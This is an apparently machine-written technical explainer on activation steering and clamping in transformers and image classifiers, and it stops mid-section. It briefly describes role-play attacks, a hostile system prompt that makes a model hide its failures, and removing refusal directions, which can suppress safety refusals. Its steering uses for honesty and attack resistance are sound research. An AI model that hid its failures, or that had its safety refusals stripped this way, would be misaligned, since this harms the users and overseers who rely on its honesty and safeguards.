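# Transferring activation steering and clamping to other networks, models and settings

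## What steering and clamping do, and what it means for them to transfer

Activation steering changes a neural network's behaviour by altering its internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The person steering picks a direction in the activations that is associated with a behaviour or concept, such as refusing requests or writing cheerfully, and shifts the activations along it. Clamping is a form of steering that holds the activations along that direction at a set value, or within set bounds, whatever the input. Researchers have used both on image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models. Success in one of these settings is only weak evidence that the method will work in another, partly because people use "transfer" to describe several different achievements.

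### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it using weights fixed during training, and passes on a new list, called an activation. An activation is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, usually thousands. Steering changes the activations, which vary with the input, but not the weights.

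Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this stream and adds to it twice, once from an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and once from a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token separately. The stream after any layer therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Steering fits easily into this design because it adds one more vector to the stream, which is the same kind of operation that every layer performs.

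The survey also notes that the arithmetic of the residual stream does not single out any coordinate, so a concept can lie along any direction. There is therefore no reason to expect coordinate 512 to represent the same thing in two separately trained networks.

### How a vector can stand for a concept

Word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers, are the classic example. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", which suggests that a single direction runs from female to male. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to activations. If a concept has a direction, the projection of an activation onto it (how far the activation extends that way) measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction strengthens the concept in the output.

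Researchers dispute how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. The strong form, that every concept a network uses has a direction, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a spiral. The weak form, that some concepts have directions, is well supported but almost impossible to refute, because any concept found not to have a direction can be treated as an exception. Even word-vector arithmetic was less general than it looked. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but under 30% in a larger one.

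In a small network trained on records of the board game Othello, the accuracy of linear classifiers depended heavily on the choice of concept. Classifiers trained to detect "black" and "white" pieces from the network's activations were only 62–75% accurate, while classifiers for "my piece" and "your piece" were 99% accurate. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear direction is well defined only for a particular model, place in the model, concept and set of data. Transferring a steering method changes at least one of these four.

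They also test whether later layers use a concept that can be read from an activation, which only an intervention can establish. If the later layers don't use the concept, pushing on it would change nothing.

### Finding a direction

There are two common ways to find a direction, and both start from examples with and without the behaviour. Suppose a layer produced just two numbers per input, and that someone recorded these eight activations:

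| Examples | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Without the behaviour | (5, 5), (1, 1), (4, 3), (2, 3) | (3, 3) |
| With the behaviour | (8, 5), (4, 1), (7, 3), (5, 3) | (6, 3) |

The mean difference is the second average minus the first, (3, 0). Scaling it to length one gives the steering direction (1, 0), so the projection of each activation onto this direction is its first number. Activation addition adds three units of this direction to every activation, which turns (4, 3) into (7, 3), one of the activations recorded with the behaviour. Clamping at 7 instead sets the first number to 7, so (4, 3) becomes (7, 3) and (8, 5) becomes (7, 5).

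A linear probe is a classifier that learns a weight for each number so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The first number alone separates them badly because its values overlap (5, 1, 4, 2 without the behaviour against 8, 4, 7, 5 with it). Subtracting the second number from the first gives 0, 0, 1, −1 against 3, 3, 4, 2, and any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts all eight correctly. The probe's direction is (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the mean difference. The second number has the same average in both groups. It helps the probe only because it shares noise with the first, and the subtraction cancels that noise.

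That is good for detecting a behaviour but risky for causing it. Moving (4, 3) three units along the probe's direction gives about (6.1, 0.9), which is far from every recorded example in either group, even though its probe score of 5.2 is higher than any real example's.

The same gap is wider in real networks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports cosine similarities for 150 probes in two language models. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median similarity between a probe's weights and the pattern of activity it detected was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. That pattern was almost identical to the mean difference, with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

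*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested which directions steer best, using a continuous series that runs from a probe to the mean difference. It tried each direction in three language models, for truthfulness and for sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was either the one that probed best or one closer to the mean difference. For sentiment, a direction between the probe and the mean difference steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference itself, though this advantage shrank or vanished when the direction was found and tested on matching texts. The mean difference is still a sensible default, and it takes little compute.

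Either method can produce a direction that mixes the intended concept with others. Networks appear to pack more concepts into an activation than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction recovered from a limited set of examples can also pick up other things that happened to accompany the behaviour. If all the polite examples are also long, the politeness direction will partly represent length. Researchers may not notice this until they use the direction in a new setting.

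### A short history

Steering began with image generators. By 2016 computer vision researchers could make a generated face smile by shifting the generator's internal vector along a "smile" direction. In 2017 a group working on text found a single unit that tracked sentiment, and they set the tone of the output by fixing that unit's value. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) count this early case of clamping among the method's roots. Alexander Turner and colleagues first steered a maze-solving agent by adding and subtracting vectors, then moved to language models in 2023. Their paper, now titled *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced activation addition with vectors taken from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, adding a "weddings" vector at the best layer made more than 90%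 of outputs about weddings, against roughly 2% without it. These results matter today as the origin of the method, though the models were tiny by present standards.

### Why steer, and what access it takes

The usual alternatives to steering are prompting, which changes the input, and fine-tuning, which retrains the weights. Fine-tuning can teach a model new skills, which steering probably cannot do, according to the paper that introduced the 2023 method. But fine-tuning needs training data and computing power, is hard to undo, and may damage other abilities. Prompting costs almost nothing, but small changes of wording can alter the result, and instructions can become less effective in long conversations. Steering needs few examples and no training in its simplest forms. It takes up no room in the prompt, and a user can switch it off at once. The user can also adjust its strength gradually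 by changing a number, which a written instruction does not allow.

None of this makes steering better than a good prompt. In the film-review test in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, activation addition turned positive reviews negative 39.5% of the time, against 26.5% for prompting and 20.7% with no intervention. But it also raised a standard measure of disfluency from 17 to 29, while prompting barely changed it. In a much larger study, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. No steering method produced more of the target concept than prompting did without also doing more harm to the model's other abilities.

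How well steering works also depends on how specific the target is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested targets at three levels of detail. On the broadest, steering could match or beat prompting. On the most specific, the score for mean-difference steering in Gemma 2 9B fell from 2.76 to 0.07, while prompting stayed near 3.0 at every level. Steering is therefore worth using when someone wants to adjust the strength of a broad trait, or wants an effect that does not depend on the model following an instruction.

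Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which many users lack. Finding a direction requires recording activations, and applying it requires changing them while the model runs. Anyone with the necessary hardware can do both on a model whose weights are public, and the developer of a closed model can do both in-house. Customers who can only exchange text with a closed model can do neither unless the provider builds a tool for it.

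### Three things called transfer

The weakest kind of transfer reuses the method but none of the numbers. For example, someone who has steered refusal in one model runs similar examples through another, records the activations there, and computes a new direction. They also have to choose the layer and steering strength again. Activation scales can differ enormously between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much activations vary within a group of similar examples and found an average variance per dimension of about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000–7,000 in a Gemma model. A push of one unit along a typical dimension is therefore ten standard deviations in the Llama model and less than a sixtieth of one in the Gemma model. The transfer succeeds if the new direction changes the new network's behaviour compared with its behaviour without steering. A failure is harder to interpret, since the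 concept may have no usable direction in that network, or the examples, layer or strength may be wrong.

A more ambitious kind of transfer takes the direction itself from one network, the source model, and uses it in another, the receiver model. The two models' activations may differ in length, which makes copying the numbers across impossible. Even if the lengths match, the axes differ, so the copied numbers would be meaningless. One remedy is to run the same neutral texts through both models, fit a linear map (a matrix that converts the source's activations into the receiver's), and apply it to the direction. This works only if the two networks arrange the concept in ways that the map can match up. Barez and colleagues distinguish the claim that networks arrive at similar procedures, which has good support, from the claim that they arrive at similar internal representations, for which the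 evidence is thinner and recent studies have found it fragile. Transferring a direction depends on the second claim.

It is natural to compare a carried direction with one found in the receiver itself. Sadeghi and Becker divide the carried direction's effect by the effect of the receiver's own direction, so 1 means the carried direction works just as well and 0.5 means it works half as well. Comparing it only with the unsteered model is not enough, because a carried direction could outperform that model and still lose most of its effect in transfer.

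In the remaining kind of transfer, the network and the direction stay the same and the inputs change, as with a new system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions), another language or a long conversation. Steering is uneven even on familiar inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews evidence that a vector that works on average can do nothing on some inputs and push the wrong way on others. In Braun's own tests on 36 sets of two-choice questions, steering was more reliable where the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, which can be checked before deployment.

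A steering strength that worked under one prompt can also fail under another because its effect depends on how likely the behaviour already was. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, modelled prompts and steering as adding to the log-odds of a behaviour (the logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not). For Llama 3.1 8B, their model's predictions on held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the network's behaviour. On this scale, a push of 2 would raise the chance of a behaviour from 2% to 13% under one prompt, and from 27% to 73% under another, so the same vector would seem weak in one test and strong in the other. A fair test therefore also measures the unsteered model under the new inputs, and compares the gain from steering there with the gain on the old ones.

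### What would count as success

In all three cases the behaviour has to change as intended by the yardstick that fits the case. Two further conditions apply throughout.

A random direction of equal size must not have the same effect. Any large enough push disturbs a network, which may then refuse more often or drop a habit for reasons unrelated to the concept. The simplest control is a random vector of the same length. Yang and colleagues use a more demanding control, in which they shuffle the examples between the two groups before computing the mean difference. This removes the concept but keeps the rest of the procedure. Shuffled groups have similar averages, so the resulting vector is usually short and needs scaling up for a fair comparison. Sadeghi and Becker instead match directions by side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences, so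 that no direction can seem more effective merely because it disturbs the model more.

The intervention must also preserve the network's other abilities, which need testing again in the new setting. Yang and colleagues found mean-difference vectors in the smaller Gemma model and tried them on English prompts, then on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. The gain in the target concept was nearly the same, at 0.314 in English and 0.309 in the other languages on a two-point scale. But the loss in fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58, and the loss in how well answers addressed the question grew from 0.27 to 0.61. On a score combining all three measures, less than half of the English benefit remained.

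## Choosing between adding, removing and clamping

Adding shifts every activation by the same amount along the steering direction, removing deletes each activation's component along it, and clamping changes an activation only when that component passes a limit. These operations can look similar on average but treat individual tokens very differently. They also depend on different measurements, which affects how much work it takes to transfer them to a new setting.

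### The formulas

Let h be the activation for one token at one layer, v a steering direction of length one, and h·v the projection of h onto v. Addition is

h ← h + αv

where the arrow means "becomes" and α is the steering strength. It raises every token's projection by α. Projection removal, which *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) calls directional ablation, is

h ← h − (h·v)v

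and leaves every token with a projection of zero. Clamping to a fixed value c is

h ← h + (c − h·v)v

so projection removal is the same thing as clamping at zero.

Activation capping comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, who used it to keep chatbots in their usual assistant persona and cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60%. It puts a floor τ under the projection:

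h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the projection is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below, the minimum is the projection minus τ, which is negative, so subtracting it raises the projection to τ. Replacing min with max makes τ an upper bound instead of a lower one, which is useful for limiting a behaviour.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, use two rules that act only on tokens below a boundary m, and both restored some of the honesty that a hostile system prompt had suppressed. Their target rule moves such a token to a chosen value s:

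if h·v < m, then h ← h + (s − h·v)v

Their mirror rule reflects it across the boundary:

if h·v < m, then h ← h + 2k(m − h·v)v

With k = 1 the reflection is exact, so a token one unit below the boundary ends one unit above it. A larger k moves it farther above the boundary than that.

Suppose that activations without the wanted behaviour have an average projection of 2, and activations with it average 6. The boundary is 4, the floor 5 and the target 6. Four tokens arrive with projections of 1, 3.9, 4.1 and 7, and each operation changes them as follows:

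| Operation | 1 becomes | 3.9 becomes | 4.1 becomes | 7 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of 4 | 5 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 11 |
| Projection removal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clamping to 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Activation capping at 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Target rule | 6 | 6 | 4.1 | 7 |
| Mirror rule, k = 1 | 7 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 7 |

Addition changes every token, so the token at 7, which needed no change, moves to 11, far above the wanted average. Projection removal and fixed clamping erase the differences between tokens, along with any information those differences held. Capping leaves the token at 7 unchanged but raises the one at 4.1, even though it was already on the right side of the boundary. The target and mirror rules leave both tokens unchanged.

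The target rule has a jump at the boundary. The tokens at 3.9 and 4.1 are almost identical, but the first moves to 6 and the second stays put, so a small rounding difference could determine whether a token moves by 2.1 or not at all. Capping avoids this because its correction shrinks to zero as the projection nears the floor. The mirror rule has no jump either, but it moves tokens more the further they are from the floor, and it reverses their order. At k = 4, the setting Herbster and colleagues chose for honesty, the token at 1 would land at 25 and the token at 3.9 at only 4.7.

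Projection removal sets the projection to zero, but a projection of zero does not necessarily mean that the behaviour is absent. In the example, activations without the behaviour have an average projection of 2, so removal pushes them below their normal range. Clamping to 2 would be a better way to switch the behaviour off.

Addition needs the new setting to have the same scale as the old one, while a threshold also needs the same zero point. Suppose a new system prompt lowers every projection in the example by 2, so that the four tokens have projections of −1, 1.9, 2.1 and 5. Addition still adds 4, but the target rule now moves the third token, which it previously left unchanged.

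### Setting the threshold

Lu and colleagues set their floor using projections from 912,000 samples in which a model either answered as itself or played one of many characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful replies and preserving abilities, and it was close to the average for ordinary assistant replies. The value at the 25th percentile depends on the mix of samples, so it would change if they included fewer characters. In a new model, the average projection of the wanted behaviour is probably a safer starting point than the 25th percentile.

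Herbster and colleagues get their boundary from a linear probe. They fit a logistic regression, which computes a score w·h + b from an activation h and converts it to a probability. The boundary is where the score is zero and the probability is one half. If v is the weight vector w scaled to length one, the projection of h onto v at the boundary is m = −b/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. They set the target s to the average projection of the wanted class plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

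For honesty in Llama 3.3 70B, they chose 36 standard deviations. They measured the spread on activations averaged over whole responses, which vary less than single-token activations, so 36 is less extreme than it sounds. Still, the "target" was well outside the wanted class, unlike the 6 in the example.

Both rules use the same vector to read the behaviour and to change it. This is a compromise, because Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for the two jobs differ. The compromise was small in three of the four combinations of model and trait that Herbster and colleagues examined, where the cosine similarity between the probe's direction and the mean difference averaged 0.94 to 0.99 across layers. The similarity fell to 0.80 for honesty in Qwen3.6-27B, where the honest and dishonest activations overlapped more. The formulas also allow reading along one unit vector, w, and pushing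 along another, d. To raise the reading by δ, one would push by δ/(w·d).

A boundary between two kinds of unusual text can also fall in the wrong place for ordinary text. In Llama, activations from neutral questions fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the rules changed answers that needed no correction. The target rule damaged general knowledge far more than the mirror rule did, which may be because it moves neutral tokens further. In the worked example, a neutral token at 3.9 moves by 2.1 under the target rule and by 0.2 under full reflection. Before using a threshold in a new setting, it is worth running ordinary text through the network and counting how many tokens the rule would change.

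### Choosing layers

The best layer for steering differs between models, even as a fraction of depth. Herbster and colleagues tried every layer and found that steering worked best at layers 26 and 29 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, about a third of the way through. In Qwen3.6-27B, it worked best halfway through, at layer 32 of 64.

The best layers to intervene on also depend on the operation and the behaviour. Lu and colleagues found that capping had to cover several adjacent layers to have a useful effect. They got the best results with layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. For honesty in the same Llama model, adding a steering vector at layer 26 alone worked best.

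Capping probably needs several layers partly because it adds only the shortfall, and later blocks can lower the projection again. Repeating it is fairly safe because a token already at the floor receives no further push. But repeated addition accumulates, so a push of 4 at each of 16 layers adds 64 in total if the layers share a direction.

*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) chooses layers by a measurement instead of a search. It steers only at layers where the average activations of the two classes have projections of opposite sign. Across eight models, this choice together with a form of rotation kept text coherent at settings where earlier rotation methods often failed to. But the sign test depends on where zero lies. In the worked example the averages are 2 and 6, both positive, so the test would skip a layer that may separate the classes well. Dividing the gap between the averages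 by the spread within each class would give a measure without this weakness.

### Choosing tokens

A model processes the whole prompt before generating its answer one token at a time, and steering can cover both stages or only one. Herbster and colleagues compared steering every token with steering only the generated ones, under a system prompt that told Llama to conceal its failures. The unsteered model scored 24 out of 100 for honesty. Addition raised the score to 75 when it covered every token and to 38 when it covered only the generated tokens. Coherence was similar, at 89 and 91. The two threshold rules also did better when they covered every token, as did all three methods in Qwen.

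A possible explanation is that each new token uses stored results from the prompt through the attention blocks, and steering only the new tokens leaves the hostile instruction intact in those results.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, steer only a few prompt tokens and none of the generated ones. This outperformed steering the full sequence on a standard test of steering towards concepts. It also gave a better trade-off between preserving general abilities and resisting attempts to suppress the concept. However, they learned the direction and strength of their vectors together by gradient descent, so the result may not hold for mean-difference vectors. A prompt-only method also can't replace a cap triggered by drift, since the drift may begin in the generated text.

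### Angle and length

Adding a vector to an activation changes both its direction and its length. The same vector turns a short activation further than a long one, so its effect is uneven when lengths vary. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured this variation at the last prompt token, three-quarters of the way through each of seven models. The standard deviation of the length was 6–9% of the average in the Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma 2 9B.

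One remedy is to make the push proportional to the activation's length, as Sadeghi and Becker do:

h ← h + a‖h‖v

This also makes it easier to compare the strength *a* between models whose activations differ in scale. The method needs care at the start of a prompt, because the first token in Llama and Qwen models can have an activation with a disproportionately large norm, and would then receive an equally disproportionate push.

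A threshold can also apply to the angle. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a floor on the cosine similarity between the activation and a direction for coherent English. Each layer's floor is midway between the tails of two recorded distributions, one from the model describing a concept in coherent English and one from it acting the concept out.

Other methods rotate the activation and keep its length fixed, on the theory that concepts lie in the angle and that a change of length only does damage. To give an activation a cosine similarity of γ with v, rotation computes

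h ← ‖h‖(γv + √(1 − γ²)u)

where u is a unit vector along the part of h that is perpendicular to v. Addition can reach the same angle if each token gets its own strength:

α = ‖h‖(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

where c is the token's cosine similarity before steering. The results differ only in length. Take an activation of length 10 with c = 0.1, and aim for γ = 0.7. Addition needs a push of 8.75 and produces a vector of length 13.9, with the perpendicular part unchanged at 9.95. Rotation keeps the length at 10 but shrinks the perpendicular part to 7.14. Everything else in the activation has become 28% weaker.

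Aparin and Gaintseva tested both halves of the theory on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The half about angles held up. Probes trained on activations rescaled to length one were within a percentage point of probes trained on the originals, while probes that saw only the length were 45–58% accurate, close to guessing. The half about length did not. They rotated activations to four target angles, with the length either kept fixed or multiplied by 1.2, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text:

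| Target cosine similarity | Perplexity relative to unsteered, length kept | Perplexity relative to unsteered, length × 1.2 | Gain on concept tests, length kept (points) | Gain on concept tests, length × 1.2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 152 | 84 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At the strongest setting, the longer vector cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, but perplexity had still risen 84-fold, so the model was useless either way. At 0.3, where the model was still fairly usable and most of the gain had already appeared, the vector's length made almost no difference. It is therefore more practical to keep the angle modest than to use a longer vector.

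An activation's length can matter even when its angle stays the same. Most transformers rescale an activation before a block reads it, so the block receives the same input from a short vector as from a long one. The block then adds its output to the original, unscaled vector in the residual stream. If rotation has shrunk the rest of the activation, the block's output outweighs that remainder more than usual. Aparin and Gaintseva similarly suggest that a fixed length leaves less room for other information once the concept takes up a large share.

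Keeping the activation's length fixed does not explain fluency on its own. When Aparin and Gaintseva rescaled activations to their original length after ordinary addition, little changed. Turning every activation towards v by the same angle also preserved length, but at high strength it raised perplexity much more than addition did.

This bears on how to read Dang and Ngo's results. They rotate activations in a plane defined by the steering direction and a second direction perpendicular to it. If x and y are the projections onto these two directions, a rotation by an angle θ replaces them with

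x cos θ − y sin θ and x sin θ + y cos θ

and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Dang and Ngo argue that an earlier formula, from a method called Angular Steering, distorts length and that theirs does not. In fact both preserve it. Suppose x and y are 3 and 4, which gives a length of 5 within the plane. At 90 degrees the earlier formula produces 0 and 5, while the rotation produces −4 and 3, and both have a length of 5. The difference is that the earlier formula sets every token to the same angle, like clamping, and the newer one turns every token by the same angle, like addition. The more coherent text must therefore come from that change or from the choice of layers.

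The best direction seems to depend less on the operation. Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotation. In the four cases where rotation could match the side effect of addition, the best steering direction was again closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

### Whether one direction can both induce and suppress

A direction that produces a behaviour when added will not necessarily stop the behaviour when removed. Addition tests whether the direction is enough to cause the behaviour, while projection removal tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If a behaviour has two independent causes inside the network, adding the direction for one could produce the behaviour, but removing that direction might not stop it because the other cause remains.

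Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested inducing and suppressing refusal in two small models from the Llama and Qwen families. One direction was enough to induce and suppress refusals that come from safety training, such as declining a harmful request. Even five directions did not reliably control refusals in general, such as declining a harmless question because of a system prompt to refuse everything. Removing the five directions had little effect in the Llama model and made the Qwen model's text incoherent. The direction for safety refusals did little to suppress general refusals.

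The evidence covers only two models and one family of behaviours, so it can't show how common this is, but it does show that whether suppression works can depend on the context, even when the outputs look alike. Someone who has raised a behaviour by addition should test suppression separately before relying on removal or a ceiling, and repeat the test for each kind of situation that triggers the behaviour.

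Removing several directions takes an extra step unless they are perpendicular to one another. Suppose an activation is (1, 1), and the directions are (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). Removing the first leaves (0, 1). Removing the second from that leaves (−0.5, 0.5), which again has a component along the first. The correct formula removes everything in the space that the directions span:

h ← h − Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹Vh

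where V is a matrix with one direction in each row, Vᵀ is its transpose, and no direction is a combination of the others.

### Running cost

At each steered layer, clamping and capping need a dot product to find the projection and a scaled addition to change it, each with one multiplication per dimension. In a model with 8,192-dimensional activations, clamping or capping at 16 layers takes 16 × 2 × 8,192 multiplications, or about 260,000 per token. A model with 70 billion weights already performs about 70 billion multiplications per token, so this adds less than 0.0004%.

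Herbster and colleagues found that steering one layer of Llama 3.3 70B did not measurably slow it down. On four graphics processors handling one request at a time, the unsteered model took 60.88 milliseconds per token, and the steered versions took between 60.62 and 61.29. Addition was slightly faster than no steering, so the differences are noise. Steering added 0.3 gigabytes to the 141.7 gigabytes of memory already in use. They did not measure servers that handle many requests at once.

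Setting up the method takes far more computation than running it. Trying addition at all 80 layers, with five strengths and 112 test prompts, requires generating and scoring 44,800 responses for one trait. Herbster and colleagues suggest searching only the middle layers, using a small test set, and reusing the same range of strengths across traits.

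## Clamping in image classifiers

An image classifier can label images correctly by relying on irrelevant features. ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, includes pictures of cartons that carry a seller's watermark, and a network trained on it can learn to use the watermark to identify cartons. Ordinary tests miss this because the test images carry the same watermarks. This kind of error could be dangerous in medicine. In ISIC2019, a set of about 25,000 photographs of skin lesions, colourful sticking plasters appear only beside harmless moles, so a network may learn to classify a lesion as benign when there is a plaster in the photograph.

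Clamping can repair a classifier without retraining it, by finding the direction that represents the artifact and holding every image's activation along that direction at the value typical of images without the artifact.

### Projective Class Artifact Compensation

Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, turned this idea into a procedure called Projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC:

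1. Find the artifact. Make a heatmap for each training image in a class, showing which pixels influenced the prediction, and group similar heatmaps together. A tight group that highlights the same corner of every picture suggests a watermark, though a person has to make the final judgement.
2. Collect images from that class with and without the artifact, and record their activations at one layer. Using a single class makes it less likely that the direction will represent the class instead of the artifact.
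3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Its weights, scaled to length one, form the concept activation vector v. This is the direction of a linear probe.
4. Average the activations of the artifact-free images to get z, and insert the following operation after the chosen layer:

h ← (I − vvᵀ)h + vvᵀz

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The first term deletes the activation's component along v, and the second puts back the component that the average artifact-free image has. Since vvᵀh is the same as (h·v)v, the formula simplifies to

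h ← h + (z·v − h·v)v

which is clamping to the fixed value c = z·v.

A clean (artifact-free) image passes through unchanged only if its projection already equals that average. Anders and colleagues therefore assume that clean images barely vary along v, and that the network represents everything else it needs in directions perpendicular to v.

A network that stops using the artifact may score worse on the test set, because the artifact predicts the class there too. Anders and colleagues therefore tested the repair by mixing v into the activations of ordinary images and checking whether clamping undid the effect. They used VGG-16, an older 16-layer image network, trained to classify the ISIC2019 lesions. Adding the plaster vector after layer 4 cut the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.30, and clamping brought it back to 0.96.

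That recovery is weak evidence, because clamping along v removes whatever the test adds along v, whether or not v represents plasters. At the input layer, adding the vector made the network less likely to diagnose a harmless mole, the opposite of a plaster's expected effect, yet clamping there raised the probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.38 to 0.83. Heatmaps of real photographs with plasters are more informative. After clamping at layer 10, the network relied less on the plaster and more on the mole, although there are few published examples.

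The best layer for clamping depended on the artifact. On ImageNet, layer 4 worked better for simple artifacts in a fixed position, such as a grey border, and layer 10 worked better for complex ones, such as the mannequin heads that often appear with stoles. The choice of examples also mattered. All the stole pictures with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole. Clamping the "rounded corners" vector at layer 10 mainly reduced the network's reliance on the stole, and it increased the reliance on the corners.

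A vector found in one class could also fail in another. Anders and colleagues trained VGG-16 to label faces as male or female, and it reached 94% accuracy partly by using shirt collars as evidence that a face was male. Few of the women in the data wore collars, so the collar vector came from photographs of men. In photographs of women, it sometimes detected long hair or a pearl necklace instead of a collar. Clamping at layer 10 corrected 8.4% of the errors on men and 3.1% of those on women, but it also changed 0.4% of the correct answers on men and 0.9% of those on women to wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell because there were far more correct answers than errors before clamping.

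### Damage to clean images

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found that clean images can vary considerably along the artifact's direction, contrary to the assumption that they barely do. They used ResNet18, an 18-layer network, to compute a vector for bright reflections in the ISIC2019 photographs. Clean photographs with pale skin or white patches also had high projections onto this vector. Clamping would therefore erase information about pale skin and white patches along with the reflections, and that information may matter for the diagnosis.

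The overlap can be large. Bareeva and colleagues also used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated bird pictures, and placed up to ten background objects in half of the training pictures of one class. In the network EfficientNet-B0, the vector for one of these objects had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the average features of a different class of bird. Clamping along this vector leaves only √(1 − 0.90²), or 44%, of that class's feature direction free to vary between images.

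Clamping all ten directions at once cut accuracy on clean pictures from 93.3% to 3.6% in ResNet18, from 91.8% to 4.6% in VGG16 and from 86.6% to 10.7% in EfficientNet-B0. ResNet18's 3.6% is the accuracy a network would get by putting every bird in the class that had the artifacts.

Anders and colleagues saw almost no damage on clean ImageNet pictures, but they clamped one direction at a time. They also used probe directions, while Bareeva and colleagues used "pattern-based" vectors. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) defines such a vector as the covariance between the activations and the artifact label, divided by the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no label, this equals the difference between the mean activations with and without the artifact.

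The mean difference describes the artifact better than the probe does. When Bareeva and colleagues added a green box to bird pictures, the resulting change in ResNet18's activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the mean difference and 0.10 with the probe. But unlike the mean difference, a probe tends to avoid directions in which clean images vary. Clamping the mean difference may therefore remove more of the artifact but also do more harm to clean images.

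### Clamping only when a condition holds

Bareeva and colleagues' remedy, Reactive ClArC, decides for each image which artifacts to clamp, if any. They tested two conditions and their combination:

- The class condition runs the image through the network normally and clamps only if the predicted class is one that the artifact is known to affect. If a network uses striped hurdles to recognise horses, for example, clamping the hurdle direction could help with horses but would hide the stripes that identify a zebra. The later layers have to run a second time whenever the condition triggers a clamp.
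- The artifact condition uses a second linear classifier to check the activation for the artifact, and clamps only if it finds one.

For ISIC2019, Bareeva and colleagues clamped reflections, plasters and pen marks. They measured accuracy on clean photographs, and again on a test set in which they had pasted a reflection onto every photograph. Each cell gives the first figure and then the second, in per cent:

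| Correction | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| Clamp every image | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
| Class condition | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| Artifact condition | 83.0 / 46.2 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| Both conditions | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

The conditions restored most of the clean accuracy, but so would a rule that never clamped anything, so the second figures are more important. The class condition improved them in all three networks, by 8 to 28 percentage points. In VGG16, clamping every image gave even higher accuracy but a lower F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms), at 24.3 against 32.1 for the class condition. Clamping every image probably gained some of its accuracy by favouring common diagnoses.

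The artifact condition barely helped VGG16, even though its reflection detector was 93.4% accurate on held-out images. The detector was trained on naturally occurring reflections and may have missed many of the pasted ones. Detectors, like thresholds, need to be retested when the inputs change.

A harder test used two classes of bird. Bareeva and colleagues put a green box in a third of the training pictures of one class and switched their labels, so that the box always meant the other class. Without correction, all three networks misclassified most test birds with a box:

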